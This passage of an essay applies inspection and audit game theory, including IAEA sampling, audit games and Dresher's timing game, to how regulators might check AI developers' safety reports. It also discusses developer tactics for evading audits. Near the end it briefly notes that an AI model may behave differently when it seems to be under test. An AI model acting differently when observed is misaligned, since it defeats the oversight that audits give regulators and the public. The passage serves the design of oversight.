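An agency can follow up discrepancies only in the claims it checks. A long safety report might contain 200 statements that an outsider could test, such as the model's score on a hacking exercise or the share of dangerous requests it refused. If each check means rerunning an experiment, the agency will get through only a small fraction of them.

IAEA inspectors have a similar problem in a store of several hundred containers, each with a declared amount of nuclear material. They measure a random sample of the containers, and the IAEA has a standard formula for the sample size.

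### The IAEA's sampling rule

The inspectors divide the items at a plant into strata, or groups of similar items. They draw items at random from each stratum and compare the operator's figure for each one with their own measurement. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* explains that a difference above a threshold counts as an alarm. Statisticians call this attribute sampling because each item either passes or fails.

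According to Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the IAEA judges a sample by its chance of including at least one falsified item when the operator has falsified enough items to obtain a significant quantity. Suppose that a stratum contains N items, that the operator has to falsify r of them, and that the inspectors measure n. Each falsified item escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If the r items escaped independently, the sample would miss all of them with probability (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to β, the acceptable chance of missing the violation, gives

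n = N(1 − β^(1/r)).

Inspectors never draw the same item twice, so the items don't escape detection quite independently, and the chance of missing all of them is slightly lower than β. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* that the formula can overstate the necessary sample by up to three items.

The number r depends on how much material each item holds. If 200 containers hold 1.6 kg of plutonium each, an operator who wants 8 kg has to empty five of them. For a 90% chance of detection, the formula gives 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/5)), or 74 containers to inspect. If a developer had to falsify five of the 200 claims in its report to hide a danger, an inspector would need to check 74 claims for the same chance of detection, assuming a check always exposes a falsehood.

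An operator can also take a little material from each of many items. Krieger and colleagues consider a pond of 2,500 spent fuel assemblies, which are bundles of 96 fuel rods containing about 2 kg of plutonium per bundle. A diverter can get 8 kg by removing four whole assemblies or by removing one rod from each of 384. Four missing assemblies are obvious to anyone who looks at them, but a random sample can easily miss them. A sample will almost certainly include some of the 384, but only the slowest instrument can tell that one rod is gone. The inspectors therefore need a mixture of instruments:

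| Instrument | Smallest loss it recognises | Time per assembly | Assemblies to check for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple light viewer | The whole assembly | 3 seconds | 172 |
| Digital light camera | 30% of the rods | 1 minute | 543 |
| Gamma-ray scanner | One rod | 7 minutes | 379 |

The plan has a 90% chance of detecting a diversion if the diverter takes the same number of rods from each assembly, whatever that number is. Krieger and colleagues also tested a smaller sample, designed for a 50% chance of detection, against an uneven diversion of 4 rods from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of another 10. The smaller sample would have detected this diversion at least 85% of the time, but they leave open whether some other uneven pattern could push the plan's chance of detection below 90%. The 90% plan would take an experienced inspector 53 hours of measurement, which they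 call unrealistic.

An AI inspector could also mix quick and laborious checks. It could compare many figures with the developer's test logs, read the full transcripts behind some of them, and rerun a few experiments. If the developer had altered the logs as well as the report, comparing the two would not reveal it, but rerunning the experiments would. Krieger and colleagues could take their instruments' limits from field trials on real fuel, but an AI inspector would have to guess how often a comparison with the logs reveals a falsified figure.

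### When one false claim is enough

Amounts of plutonium can be added together, so the IAEA can calculate how many items a diverter has to falsify to take a given amount. *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* (Sanborn, 1981) describes a way to calculate sample sizes so that the chance of detection depends only on the total amount falsified, however the operator distributes it. Claims in a safety report have no common unit like the kilogram. Most could be false without affecting any decision, while one could determine whether the developer may release the model.

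The number of checks depends heavily on how many false claims the developer needs:

| False claims needed, out of 200 | Checks for 90% detection | Detection with 74 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 99% |
| 5 | 74 | 90% |
| 2 | 137 | 60% |
| 1 | 180 | 37% |

When the developer needs only one false claim, sampling barely reduces the inspector's work, because a 90% chance of finding that claim requires checking 90% of the report. An agency that could check only 20 claims, or 10% of the report, would find it 10% of the time. If the developer's loss from exposure is 9, the deterrence condition from the basic game implies that a 10% chance of exposure deters it only when the false claim is worth 1 or less.

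Uniform sampling also lets the developer pad its report to reduce the risk of being caught. If it adds 200 trivial but true claims to the original 200 and the agency still makes 20 checks, the chance that the agency picks the decisive claim falls from 10% to 5%. A plant operator gains much less by bringing in extra containers, because inspectors can put containers with very little plutonium in a separate stratum.

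The nuclear rule has a milder form of the same problem. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) examines the assumption that every item in a stratum holds the average mass. Suppose the 200 containers hold 1.6 kg on average, but ten hold 4 kg each. The operator then needs to empty only two containers, and a sample of 74 detects this 60% of the time instead of 90%. The IAEA can correct for this if it knows which containers are heavier, but an inspector of safety reports has to judge how important each claim is.

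A developer could instead falsify many results slightly. Suppose that it lowers every dangerous-capability score by half a standard error and that the agency repeats 20 of the tests. If the agency examines each result separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm overall, it catches the developer only about 19% of the time. If it adds up all 20 differences and tests the total, it catches the developer 72% of the time, because independent errors partly cancel while the falsifications add up. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* examines adding a similar test to the IAEA's item-by-item tests, and finds that testing the combined difference works better against small falsifications. An AI agency could run both kinds of test on the same 20 checks, but would have to split the permitted false alarms between them.

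### Matching the checks to the gain

Stratified sampling groups claims by importance and samples the more important groups more heavily. To set the sampling rates, the inspector needs to know what the developer would gain from falsifying each claim.

In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) study this problem using the example of a hospital whose employees might look up patients' records without permission. The hospital announces how likely it is to audit each kind of target, and an employee who knows these probabilities picks the most rewarding violation. The hospital also chooses the punishment, but harsh penalties harm it by creating a fearful workplace. Blocki and colleagues show that, in the best plan, every target the violator passes over is either never audited or audited just often enough to make it no more attractive than the target the violator chooses. Auditing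 a target more often than this would waste checks, and auditing it less often would attract the violation.

If the inspector has enough checks, it can remove the gain from every claim. With perfect detection, it has to check each claim at the break-even rate from the basic game, d/(b + d), where d is now the gain from falsifying that claim and b is the loss from being caught. Take a report with 16 checkable claims and a loss of b = 9:

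| Claims | Gain from falsifying one | Probability of a check | Expected checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 decisive claims | 9 | 50% | 1 |
| 4 supporting claims | 3 | 25% | 1 |
| 10 minor claims | 1 | 10% | 1 |

Three checks are enough to deter every falsehood. If the inspector checked every claim at the same rate, that rate would have to be 50% to protect the two decisive claims, which would take eight checks. The inspector can also fix the number at exactly three by drawing one claim at random from each group.

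Telling several lies doesn't help the developer. If the gains add up and the developer takes a single loss of 9 if caught, falsifying two minor claims gains 2 with probability 80% and loses 9 with probability 20%, for an average loss of 0.2. Falsifying both decisive claims always fails because the inspector always checks one of them. Every other combination also produces an average loss.

With fewer than three checks the inspector can't deter everything, but it can still limit what the developer gains:

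| Checks | Decisive claims | Supporting claims | Minor claims | Developer's best gain | Best gain under uniform checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 46% | 19% | 3% | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 38% | 6% | 0% | 2.3 | 7.9 |

In the two-check plan, the developer gains the same 0.7 from falsifying any of the 16 claims, so it might well falsify a decisive one. An inspector who cares more about the decisive claims can check them at their full rate of 50%, check the supporting claims at their full rate of 25%, and skip the minor claims. The developer then gains 1 by falsifying a minor claim and nothing by falsifying any other. The auditor in Blocki and colleagues' model makes this kind of choice by working out the best plan for each target the violator might choose, then picking the plan that leads to the least harmful violation.

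The inspector needs more checks when each one is less reliable. If a check exposes a falsehood only half the time, the inspector has to double its probability of checking each claim. It then needs six checks, covering both decisive claims, two supporting claims and two minor ones. If it checked all claims with equal probability, it would have to check all 16. If checks exposed fewer than half of falsehoods, a false decisive claim would be worth making even if the inspector always checked it.

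The inspector may also lack the right experts. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only certain targets. Suppose that both decisive claims concern biological weapons and that the agency's one biologist has time to check only one. With perfect detection, choosing the claim by tossing a coin is just enough to deter falsification. With 50% detection, a false claim has only a 25% chance of being exposed, and falsifying one is worth 4.5 to the developer, however many computer-security experts the agency employs.

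Some checks cover several claims at once. *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2024) models an inspector who places a few imperfect detectors on a network, such as a gas pipeline system, where each detector monitors several components. The raw records of one experiment might likewise support a dozen statements in a safety report. If both decisive claims came from the same records, examining those records half the time would protect both, and the expected number of checks would fall from three to two and a half. Bahamondes and Dahan find that choosing the best detector locations is computationally hard on large networks, but a report with 16 claims, or even 200, should be much easier to handle.

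### Finding the decisive claims

All these calculations depend on estimates of what each falsehood is worth to the developer. A moderate error does moderate harm. If the inspector values a decisive claim at 9 when it is worth 12, the developer gains 1.5 on average by falsifying it at the 50% checking rate, and the inspector would have to check it 57% of the time to remove that gain. Putting a claim in the wrong group is much worse. If the inspector mistakes a claim worth 9 for a minor one and checks it 10% of the time, the developer gains 7.2 on average by falsifying it.

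Claims that matter only in combination are easy to misjudge. Krieger and colleagues found a small version of this problem in a pond with two kinds of fuel. Their samples would detect the loss of 8 kg from either kind alone with 90% probability, but the loss of 2 kg from one kind and 6 kg from the other with only 88%. Seven more checks in each group restored the 90% for the splits they had listed, but a finer split still brought it slightly below 90%.

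A safety report could have a larger gap. Suppose two apparently minor claims in different chapters together support a false conclusion worth 9 to the developer. If the inspector checks each claim independently with 10% probability, the developer escapes detection 81% of the time and gains 5.6 on average.

The inspector should therefore start from the report's conclusions. For each conclusion that affects a decision, such as whether the model needs stronger safeguards before release, the inspector can list the claims it depends on. If there are three claims and the conclusion would be wrong if any one were false, the inspector needs to check each of them half the time, or one and a half checks on average. If the conclusion would be wrong only if all three were false, checking one of them half the time is enough. A regulator could therefore reduce the number of checks an audit needs by requiring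 developers to support important conclusions with several independent tests.

Even a good list of claims leaves out the results that the developer chose not to report. To find those, the inspector would have to sample from a list of all the tests the developer ran, and would need a way to verify that the list was complete. The IAEA faces the same problem with material that a state never declared.

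Blocki and colleagues argue that an audit plan should work even when the people it covers know the plan. An AI agency could therefore publish the probability that it will check each type of claim, as long as it drew the individual claims only after developers had filed their reports.

### Checking reassuring reports more often

The contents of a report can also affect how closely an inspector looks at it. Economists have studied this since the 1970s as costly state verification. In the standard example, a lender can't see a borrower's profits without paying for an inspection. The lender inspects when the borrower reports that it can't repay in full, because a dishonest borrower would want to report the same thing.

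Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, apply similar reasoning to welfare claims, loan applications and taxes. Each applicant knows its own circumstances and makes a report, and the agency pays more for some reports than for others. The agency announces in advance how often it will audit each kind of report. If pay is what a given report earns and penalty is what a caught liar loses, the gain from making that report falsely is

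pay − (probability of an audit) × penalty.

Das and colleagues find a simple form for nearly optimal rules. The agency chooses a level u, the most that a lie may be worth. It never audits reports that pay less than u, and audits the others with a probability of about (pay − u)/penalty. Applicants tell the truth if an honest report would earn them more than u, and lie if it would earn them less. Setting u at the lowest honest payment removes the incentive to lie, but the agency may prefer to tolerate some lying if audits are expensive.

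For safety reports, the rule means auditing the most reassuring ones most often. Suppose that a developer gains 9 if it reports a low risk, because it can release its model without restrictions. It gains 3 if it reports a moderate risk and nothing if it reports a high one, and it ends up with a loss of 9 if it is caught lying. The agency then has to audit 50% of the low-risk reports, 25% of the moderate-risk ones and none of the high-risk ones. If three of six developers report a low risk, two a moderate risk and one a high risk, the agency needs two audits on average, compared with three if it audited all six reports at a 50% rate.

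An inspection rate of only one-third would deter a developer whose model poses a moderate risk from reporting a low one, since an honest report already gives it a payoff of 3. Deterring developers whose models pose a high risk requires the 50% rate, and the agency can't tell from the reports which developers those are.

A developer has little to gain from inventing a danger, so the report with the most alarming results is a lower priority for auditing, even though an inspector might instinctively start there. That report may still need urgent attention from whoever decides whether the model is safe to use. Often, though, a developer admits that its model is dangerous but says that its safeguards are strong enough. The claim about the safeguards is the reassuring one, so it should get the high audit rate.

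The rule also treats reports that earn the same reward equally. Suppose a model must score below 20% on some test to avoid restrictions. Scores of 3% and 19% have the same effect, so they should face the same audit rate. If the agency audited only scores close to 20%, a dishonest developer would report 3%. An agency looking for honest mistakes would instead concentrate on scores like 19%, where a small error could change the outcome.

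Das and colleagues find that when the audit budget is very small, everyone makes the report that pays the most, true or not, and the agency should use all its audits on that report. Under such a budget, AI developers would all claim low risk, so uniformly reassuring reports could mean either that the models were safe or that the agency could not audit enough to deter lying.

Das and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, an agency gains nothing by waiting to see how many developers claimed a low risk before setting its rates. Penalties must rise no faster than rewards in proportion, and each applicant must be too small to affect the overall mix of reports. The example above meets the first condition but not the second, because one developer out of six changes the mix a great deal. The theorem therefore leaves open whether an AI agency would gain by waiting.

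Under report-dependent auditing, honest developers with the safest models face the most audits and therefore the most false alarms. This burden is easier to justify if the agency first investigates discrepancies confidentially.

### How reviewers choose what to check today

Reviewers of system cards and risk reports have much less freedom to choose which claims to check than inspection-game models assume. Brundage and colleagues found that most reviewers see only public material, so they can check only claims that an outsider can test. The others work under contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the developer can influence what they examine, so outsiders usually can't find out why a reviewer tested one claim and not another.

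If the developer helps to set the scope, it knows before publication that the reviewer will not check some claims. In the 16-claim example, if the contract left out one decisive claim, the developer would gain the full 9 by falsifying it, however carefully the reviewer examined the other 15. Such a review can still find honest mistakes, which many developers may want, but it does little to deter a developer that is willing to lie.

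A reviewer who chose freely would probably begin with the most important claims. This is better than uniform sampling, but a developer who can predict the choice can falsify claims that won't be checked. If a reviewer with two checks always examines the two decisive claims, the developer can gain 3 by falsifying a supporting claim. If the reviewer instead draws one decisive and one supporting claim at random, the developer's best gain falls to 1.

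Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria instead of only validating the tests a company has chosen, and to adjust an audit's scope when problems emerge. They also want to keep companies from gaming the criteria. Random selection is not one of their eight design principles, but it would fit well with these three. An auditor could use part of its time to check claims drawn at random after the report is final, and the rest to examine whatever looked wrong, including any section where the random checks had found a discrepancy.

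Random selection would not solve the problem of access. At lower assurance levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, so a developer that supplied false test logs could pass a check of any claim the auditor selected. The contract would also have to stop the developer from refusing access after learning which claims were selected. Otherwise, it could cooperate on the true claims and cite confidentiality to block checks of the false ones.

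## Announced and unannounced inspections over time

A developer that releases several models a year can watch what the inspector does after each one. If the inspector can do only one audit that year and uses it in March, the developer knows that nobody will check the reports it files in June and September. The inspector therefore has to decide when to use its audits, and whether it matters that the developer knows about them in advance.

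### One audit and four releases

Dresher's 1962 game fits this situation. Suppose a developer releases four models in a year, files a report with each, and may falsify one of the reports. The inspector can audit one report, at the time of its release, and an audit always detects a falsehood in that report. The developer gains 1 from an undetected falsehood and loses 1 from a detected one, and the inspector's payoffs are the opposite. Both sides know whether the inspector has used its audit.

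The solution starts from the last release. An inspector that still has its audit uses it there, so the developer complies and gets 0. If the inspector has already used its audit, the developer files a false report and gains 1.

One release earlier, at the third, the inspector audits with probability p if the audit is still unused. A false report then earns the developer (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average. An honest report earns nothing at that release, but with probability p the inspector uses up the audit and the developer can gain 1 at the last release, so honesty is worth p on average. The two reports are worth the same when p = 1/3, and the developer's average gain is then also 1/3.

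At the second release, honesty is worth 1 if the inspector audits and 1/3 if it doesn't, so 1 − 2p = p + (1 − p)/3, which gives p = 1/4. At the first release, the same calculation gives p = 1/5.

| Releases left | Probability of an audit, if still unused | Developer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

At the start of the year, the audit has a 20% chance of falling on each of the first three reports and a 40% chance of falling on the last. The inspector tends to delay it because an unused audit protects every remaining report.

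One audit gives little protection, though. In equilibrium the developer falsifies its report with the same probabilities of 20%, 25% and 33% while the audit is unused. The developer gets away with a false report in 72% of years, the inspector catches it in 12%, and it stays honest all year in only 16%.

### Any number of releases and audits

Dresher gave the value of the game but not the audit probabilities. Von Stengel found a formula for them that covers any number of releases n, any number of audits m and any penalty. If the developer loses b times what it would have gained, then

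p = s(n−1, m−1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) bᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to m.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i releases out of n. With one audit, the formula reduces to p = 1/(n + b), which gives 1/5, 1/4 and 1/3 for n = 4, 3 and 2 when b = 1. A heavier penalty lets the inspector wait longer. If b = 9, it audits the first of four reports with a probability of only 1/13 and keeps the audit for the last report 77% of the time.

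The audit probability doesn't depend on how many false reports the developer plans or whether earlier ones succeeded, so the inspector can set it without knowing whether the reports it skipped were true. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty is a fixed multiple of the gain. Under a flat fine, the best audit rate would depend on how many violations the developer still planned, which the inspector can't observe.

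If the inspector commits to these probabilities in advance, the developer complies until the last audit has been used. Suppose a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as an uncaught one, and there is one audit for four releases. The developer then files a false report in 94% of years without commitment and 60% with it. With commitment, the false report always comes after the audit, so the inspector never catches it.

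| Audits for four releases | Years with a false report, b = 1 | Years with a false report, b = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 23% |
| 2 | 27% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

### When the quota runs out

Avenhaus and Krieger reject practitioners' worry that an operator could wait until the last inspection is over and then cheat, because waiting is not an equilibrium strategy in any of the games in their book. If a developer always waited, the inspector would save its audit for the last release, leaving no later release on which to cheat.

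That answer assumes that the inspector can react. An inspector committed to the random schedule above can't start saving its audit, so the developer loses nothing by waiting. Its average gain is 0.6 whether it files a false report at once or waits for the audit to pass. So practitioners are right to worry about a committed inspector with a known quota. A fixed annual number of audits is easy for outsiders to verify, and it works well when the inspector chooses which reports to audit from a single round, after everyone has filed. But a developer that files repeatedly can track how many audits remain.

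The inspector can avoid the countdown by fixing the probability of an audit instead of the number of audits. Suppose it tosses a coin after each of the four releases and audits on heads. With b = 1, a 50% chance of an audit removes the gain from a false report, and an audit in March does not reduce the chance of another in June. The developer therefore complies all year. The inspector makes two audits a year on average. With a fixed quota of two, there would have been a false report in 27% of years.

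In *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, slides for an IAEA conference talk, Krieger and Avenhaus (2018) compare a fixed number of inspections with a random number that has the same average. They note that the fixed number has no deterrent effect and that the random number may take more effort. In the coin example, the inspector would need three or four audits in 31% of years. Pooling several developers makes the budget steadier. If six developers file four reports each, the inspector would need 12 audits a year on average, and fewer than 7 or more than 17 in only about 2% of years.

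A random number of inspections works better than a fixed number only if the operator can choose honesty and the average inspection rate is high enough to remove the gain from cheating. Avenhaus and Krieger solve a three-step game in which the operator must violate exactly once. Its average payoff is 1 − 2 × (expected inspections)/3 whether the number of inspections is fixed or random, because an operator that can't choose honesty can't be deterred. If a random number of audits averages one for every four releases, a developer faces a 25% chance of an audit each time, which is too low to deter it. It files a false report at the first opportunity and escapes 75% of the time, compared with 60% under a fixed single audit. An agency that can sustain a high enough rate should therefore decide by an independent random draw after each report whether to audit. Otherwise, it should use a fixed quota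 and tend to save its audits for later reports.

Dresher's game also assumes that an audit exposes only a violation committed in the same period. That fits weapons tests better than safety reports, which stay on file and can be audited later. If the agency waited for all four reports and then audited one at random, a single false report would face a 25% chance of exposure whichever period it came from, and its average value to the developer would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. But by then the false claim could have been helping the developer for most of a year.

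### Visits the operator can see and visits it can't

Avenhaus and Krieger's model of interim visits to a nuclear plant, discussed earlier under false alarms, can also be used to measure the value of keeping the date of a visit secret. In the case considered here, the inspector makes one visit before the annual inventory, with no false alarms and no missed violations. The operator may start a violation at any moment. As before, it gains d for each year the violation stays hidden and loses b when the inspector finds it.

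Suppose first that the operator notices the visit when it happens. It can start the violation on 1 January and keep it hidden until the visit, or start just after the visit and keep it hidden until the inventory. The inspector's best choice is to visit at the end of June, which makes the two periods equal. The violation then stays hidden for half a year, and the operator complies if b is more than 0.5d.

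The inspection doesn't need to be a surprise here. Avenhaus and Krieger note that the inspector would gain nothing by replacing the midyear date with a random one that has the same average. The operator reacts to the visit after it has taken place, and the inspector's only protection is that the periods before and after it are short.

If the operator can't tell when the visit takes place, it must choose when to start a violation without knowing the visit's date. Harvey Diamond solved this version in 1982. The inspector draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and visits after a fraction 1 − e^(−U) of the year. Half of these visits fall before the last week of May, and none falls after the middle of August, because the year-end inventory will soon reveal any violation that starts later. Under this schedule, a violation that starts before the middle of August stays hidden for 1/e of the year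 on average, about four and a half months, and later ones stay hidden for less time. The operator complies if b is more than 0.37d.

Avenhaus's 2004 paper prints the inequality for this second condition the wrong way round, so that the operator cheats when the penalty is large compared with the gain and complies when it is small. Just after it, he correctly concludes that hiding the visit lowers the penalty needed for compliance. The 2020 book has the inequality the right way round, and its derivation from Diamond's model gives 1/e.

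Secrecy is worth more when there are several visits. The table gives the smallest penalty that secures compliance, as a multiple of d:

| Interim visits a year | Operator sees the visits | Operator can't see them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

With k visits, the first column is 1/(k + 1) and the second is close to 1/(2k + 2/3), so one hidden visit does nearly as much as two visible ones. Secrecy matters less when visits are unreliable. With one visit that detects only half of violations, the smallest penalty is 0.67d if the visit is visible and 0.61d if it is hidden.

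A team of inspectors walking through a plant is hard to hide. Avenhaus and Krieger associate unobservable inspections with instruments and remote surveillance. An operator can see a camera but doesn't know when somebody will look at the pictures. An unannounced visit is therefore still observable in this model, and the operator learns from it that the next one may be far off.

These results also depend on whether the evidence of a violation lasts. Plutonium removed from a plant in February is still missing in June, even if the operator has a month's notice of the inspection. An operator that could undo a violation before a known date and resume it afterwards would have nothing to fear from an announced visit, so surprise matters most in such cases.

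### What the IAEA does

The model safeguards agreement of the early 1970s makes announced visits the rule. The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at plants that process plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week's notice at reactors and most other places. It may carry out a portion of its routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. But it should also tell the state, where practicable, roughly when to expect inspections, and limit practical difficulties for the operator.

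The IAEA uses short-notice random inspections, a compromise between announced and unannounced inspections, at some plants that make reactor fuel from low enriched uranium. The operator records its receipts and shipments in a "mailbox", a declaration that it can't change afterwards, and keeps the items on site for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive on a random date and compare the items with the record. A few hours' notice does little harm because the operator made its declaration before it knew inspectors were coming.

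Inspectors need faster access to centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium. An operator could in principle rearrange the pipes between the machines to make weapons material and, given enough time, put them back before inspectors arrived. Under an arrangement worked out in the early 1980s, inspectors can ask to enter the machine halls and should get in within about two hours.

Unannounced visits burden both sides. The operator must keep its records up to date every day, have escorts available and perhaps interrupt its work. The agency must have inspectors ready at odd times and can't easily visit several plants in one trip. Avenhaus and Krieger think that even the exact random dates from Diamond's model could create too many problems, and suggest using the nearest practical date.

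### Restaurant inspections in Los Angeles

Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, measured how much a short warning helps the businesses being inspected. Los Angeles County inspects restaurants and food shops one to three times a year without notice. Hotels, food courts and supermarkets often contain several separate businesses, and an inspector sometimes checks more than one on the same day. Once the inspector arrives at the first, the others have time to clean up.

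Makofske compared each business's inspections on days when it was the only one inspected in its building with its inspections on days when it was one of several. The sample covered 9,545 inspections of 1,913 businesses between October 2015 and March 2018.

| Found per inspection | One of several that day | Increase when it was the only one |
|---|---|---|
| All violations | 3.59 | 7.75% |
| Critical violations | 0.76 | 12.2% |
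| Major critical violations | 0.17 | 16.3% |

Major violations, the most serious kind, rose by the largest percentage, but from a low base. The 16.3% increase amounts to about one more for every 36 inspections.

Makofske regards these figures as a lower bound on the effect of a warning, because on days with several inspections the first business visited had no warning, and the data don't record which one it was. The estimates held up after allowing for the weekday, the month, the year and the score at the previous inspection. However, an inspector with three kitchens to check in one building may look less carefully at each, which would also reduce the number of violations found on days with several inspections. Makofske couldn't separate the inspector's habits from the business's, since the two overlapped almost completely in the data.

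Makofske concludes that compliance would improve if the county stopped grouping its inspections, because businesses that wanted to keep their average grades would have to be cleaner every day. This conclusion is an inference from what inspectors found under a mix of the two kinds of visit, since the county didn't change its policy during the study period.

Makofske cites earlier studies of Canadian petroleum storage sites, American steel producers and Norwegian industrial plants. The studies estimated how likely an inspection was at a given time and found that firms complied better when one was more likely.

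Economic theory doesn't always favour surprise inspections. Dechenaux and Andrew (2019), in *Announced or Surprise Inspections and Oligopoly Competition*, model a few competing firms that decide how much to produce, whether to comply and how much effort to put into avoiding detection. Whether surprise inspections achieve more compliance than announced ones depends on the number of firms, the demand for their product and the cost of complying. Market conditions can also reverse the effect of a higher fine or more frequent inspections. Dechenaux and Andrew advise regulators to look at the market before choosing between announced and surprise inspections. A rule that suits restaurants may not suit AI, because a county has thousands of kitchens and only a handful of companies sell the most capable models.

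Wagner and Knoepfle's result from the discussion of commitment also favors announced inspections, but for a different reason. An inspector that can't commit in advance does best with dates the firm knows, because the firm will then notice if the inspections stop.

### What surprise could mean for a safety report

A filed report is more like missing plutonium than a dirty kitchen, because the developer can't undo it on learning that an auditor is coming. If it reported that its model scored 12% on a test of hacking skills, it can't withdraw the figure. But it can alter the evidence behind the figure by editing logs or rerunning the test under easier conditions until it gets the number it wants. A mailbox would limit this by having the developer deposit its test records with a third party when it files the report. The developer could instead deposit a digital fingerprint of the records, a short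 code that no longer matches if anyone alters the files. The agency would then lose little by giving weeks of notice before examining the records.

Deposited records don't help if the developer falsified them before filing, as it might if it expected an audit. The agency would have to rerun some tests, and surprise would become useful again because the developer could prepare for a rerun. Different kinds of surprise protect different claims:

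| What the developer doesn't know | What it protects | How the developer might still prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Which claims the agency will check | Any claim in the report | Preparing evidence for every claim |
| Which questions the test will contain | Test scores that training could inflate | Training on similar questions |
| When the agency will test the public product | Promises about safeguards in daily use | Identifying the agency's accounts |
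| When the agency will visit the company | Working practices, such as security and monitoring | Being on its best behaviour once the visit starts |

The choice of claims is the cheapest to hide. It takes no travel and no secret equipment, only a draw after the filing deadline.

A hidden test set is harder to maintain. Suppose a report says that a model can't answer difficult questions about growing dangerous viruses. If the developer knew the agency's questions, it could train the model to fail only those, and a rerun would seem to confirm the claim. The agency can prevent this by writing its own questions and keeping them secret. But when it runs them on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to record them, so the agency should assume that each set is secret only until its first use. Specialists have to write each new set, and an agency that reuses old ones to save money gradually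 loses the advantage of an unannounced test.

Testing the public product comes closest to Diamond's unobservable visit. An agency can open ordinary paid accounts and send requests from time to time. Suppose a developer reported that a filter blocks requests for help with pathogens, and later weakened the filter because customers complained of false refusals. A visit to the company every June would give the developer time to restore the filter, but hidden tests would not. If every test recognised a weakened filter and a full audit followed at the end of the year, twelve hidden tests a year would expose the change after 15 days on average. Twelve evenly spaced visible tests would take 28 days.

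AI auditing currently has no equivalent of that final audit. Nuclear inspectors can take an inventory at the end of the year, which Diamond's model treats as certain to reveal a violation, so its inspector can stop visiting in August. Without a final audit, an AI agency should keep testing all year, without testing less often towards the end. It would also have to vary the accounts it uses, since a developer that recognised them could give them the stronger filter, and an AI model may behave differently when it seems to be under test.

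### Where the developer must open the door

Many of the most important claims can't be checked using the public product. A developer may report that its model couldn't help a novice build a weapon even without its safeguards. The public version refuses such requests, so testing it reveals little about what the model can do. To check the claim, the agency needs a version with the refusals removed. It may need to test the model before release, when there is no public product. It may also need thousands of long runs, which use more computing power than an ordinary customer can buy.

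The developer has to set up the account, prepare the special version and reserve the computers, so it knows the date and approximate size of the test well in advance. Under current contracts, it can often influence the date too. An unannounced inspection of this kind is therefore practically impossible.

The delay also gives a dishonest developer time to connect the agency's account to a weaker model, whereas a plant operator can't replace its stock of plutonium overnight. The agency would then accurately measure the low capabilities of the wrong model. Drawing the claims at random would not help, because every rerun would use the substitute. The agency would have to confirm that it was testing the model the report described, for example by comparing the model file with a fingerprint that the developer deposited when it filed the report.

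An agency could recover part of the surprise by arranging access in advance. The law or the contract could require the developer to provide, for each model a report covers, a permanent account with the model's refusals removed, reserved computing time and a named employee who must answer questions within a day. The agency could then start a test at any time. The developer would see the test running, so it should not know how many more the agency planned for that year. Drawing the test dates at random, independently of one another and at a published average rate, would be safer still.

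Permanent access creates a security risk for honest developers. Thieves would want a version of a dangerous model without refusals, and every extra account gives them another way to reach it. The agency would need security as good as the developer's, and the two would have to agree on who was responsible if somebody stole the login. Permanent access is easiest to justify for the few models whose reports contain a claim that only such access can test. For the others, the agency can announce its inspections, provided that the developer has already deposited its records and doesn't know which claims the agency will choose to check.

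## The incentives of the inspectors

Hidden tests and permanent accounts help only if the inspector wants to use them. Without a public commitment, the violation rate depends on the inspector's payoffs. The examples so far have assumed that the inspector wants to avoid missing violations, but an auditor that depends on its clients' fees may be more afraid of finding a violation than of missing one.

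Suppose the auditor in the running example loses its client whenever it reports a violation. If the client is worth 0.5 to the auditor, its loss from a caught violation rises from 0.5 to 1, and the violation rate doubles from 20% to 40%. If the client is worth more than 0.8, the auditor loses more by auditing and catching a violation than by missing it, so it never audits and every developer violates. A public official's fear of lawsuits and appeals raises the violation rate in the same way.

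To counter this, a regulator could pay the auditor for each violation it catches or fine it for each one it misses. In the basic game the two methods work equally well, because the auditor's choice depends only on the difference between its payoffs for catching and missing a violation. A reward of 1 for a catch or a fine of 1 for a miss would cut violations from 20% to 10%. But the basic game assumes that the developer doesn't know how hard the auditor will look, and a developer that chooses its own auditor usually knows roughly how hard it will look.

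### Rewarding catches or rewarding vigilance

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a market of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, in which the companies can see how good their auditors are. An auditor can be thorough, which costs it 1 and lets it catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or superficial, which costs nothing and catches nobody. The companies race to bring a new capability to market. One that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast, but runs a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If an auditor catches it, it has to slow to half the speed of a safe company. Over time, auditors and companies copy whichever of their peers are doing better. Without auditing, the companies skip safety work, even though they would earn more in total if they all did it.

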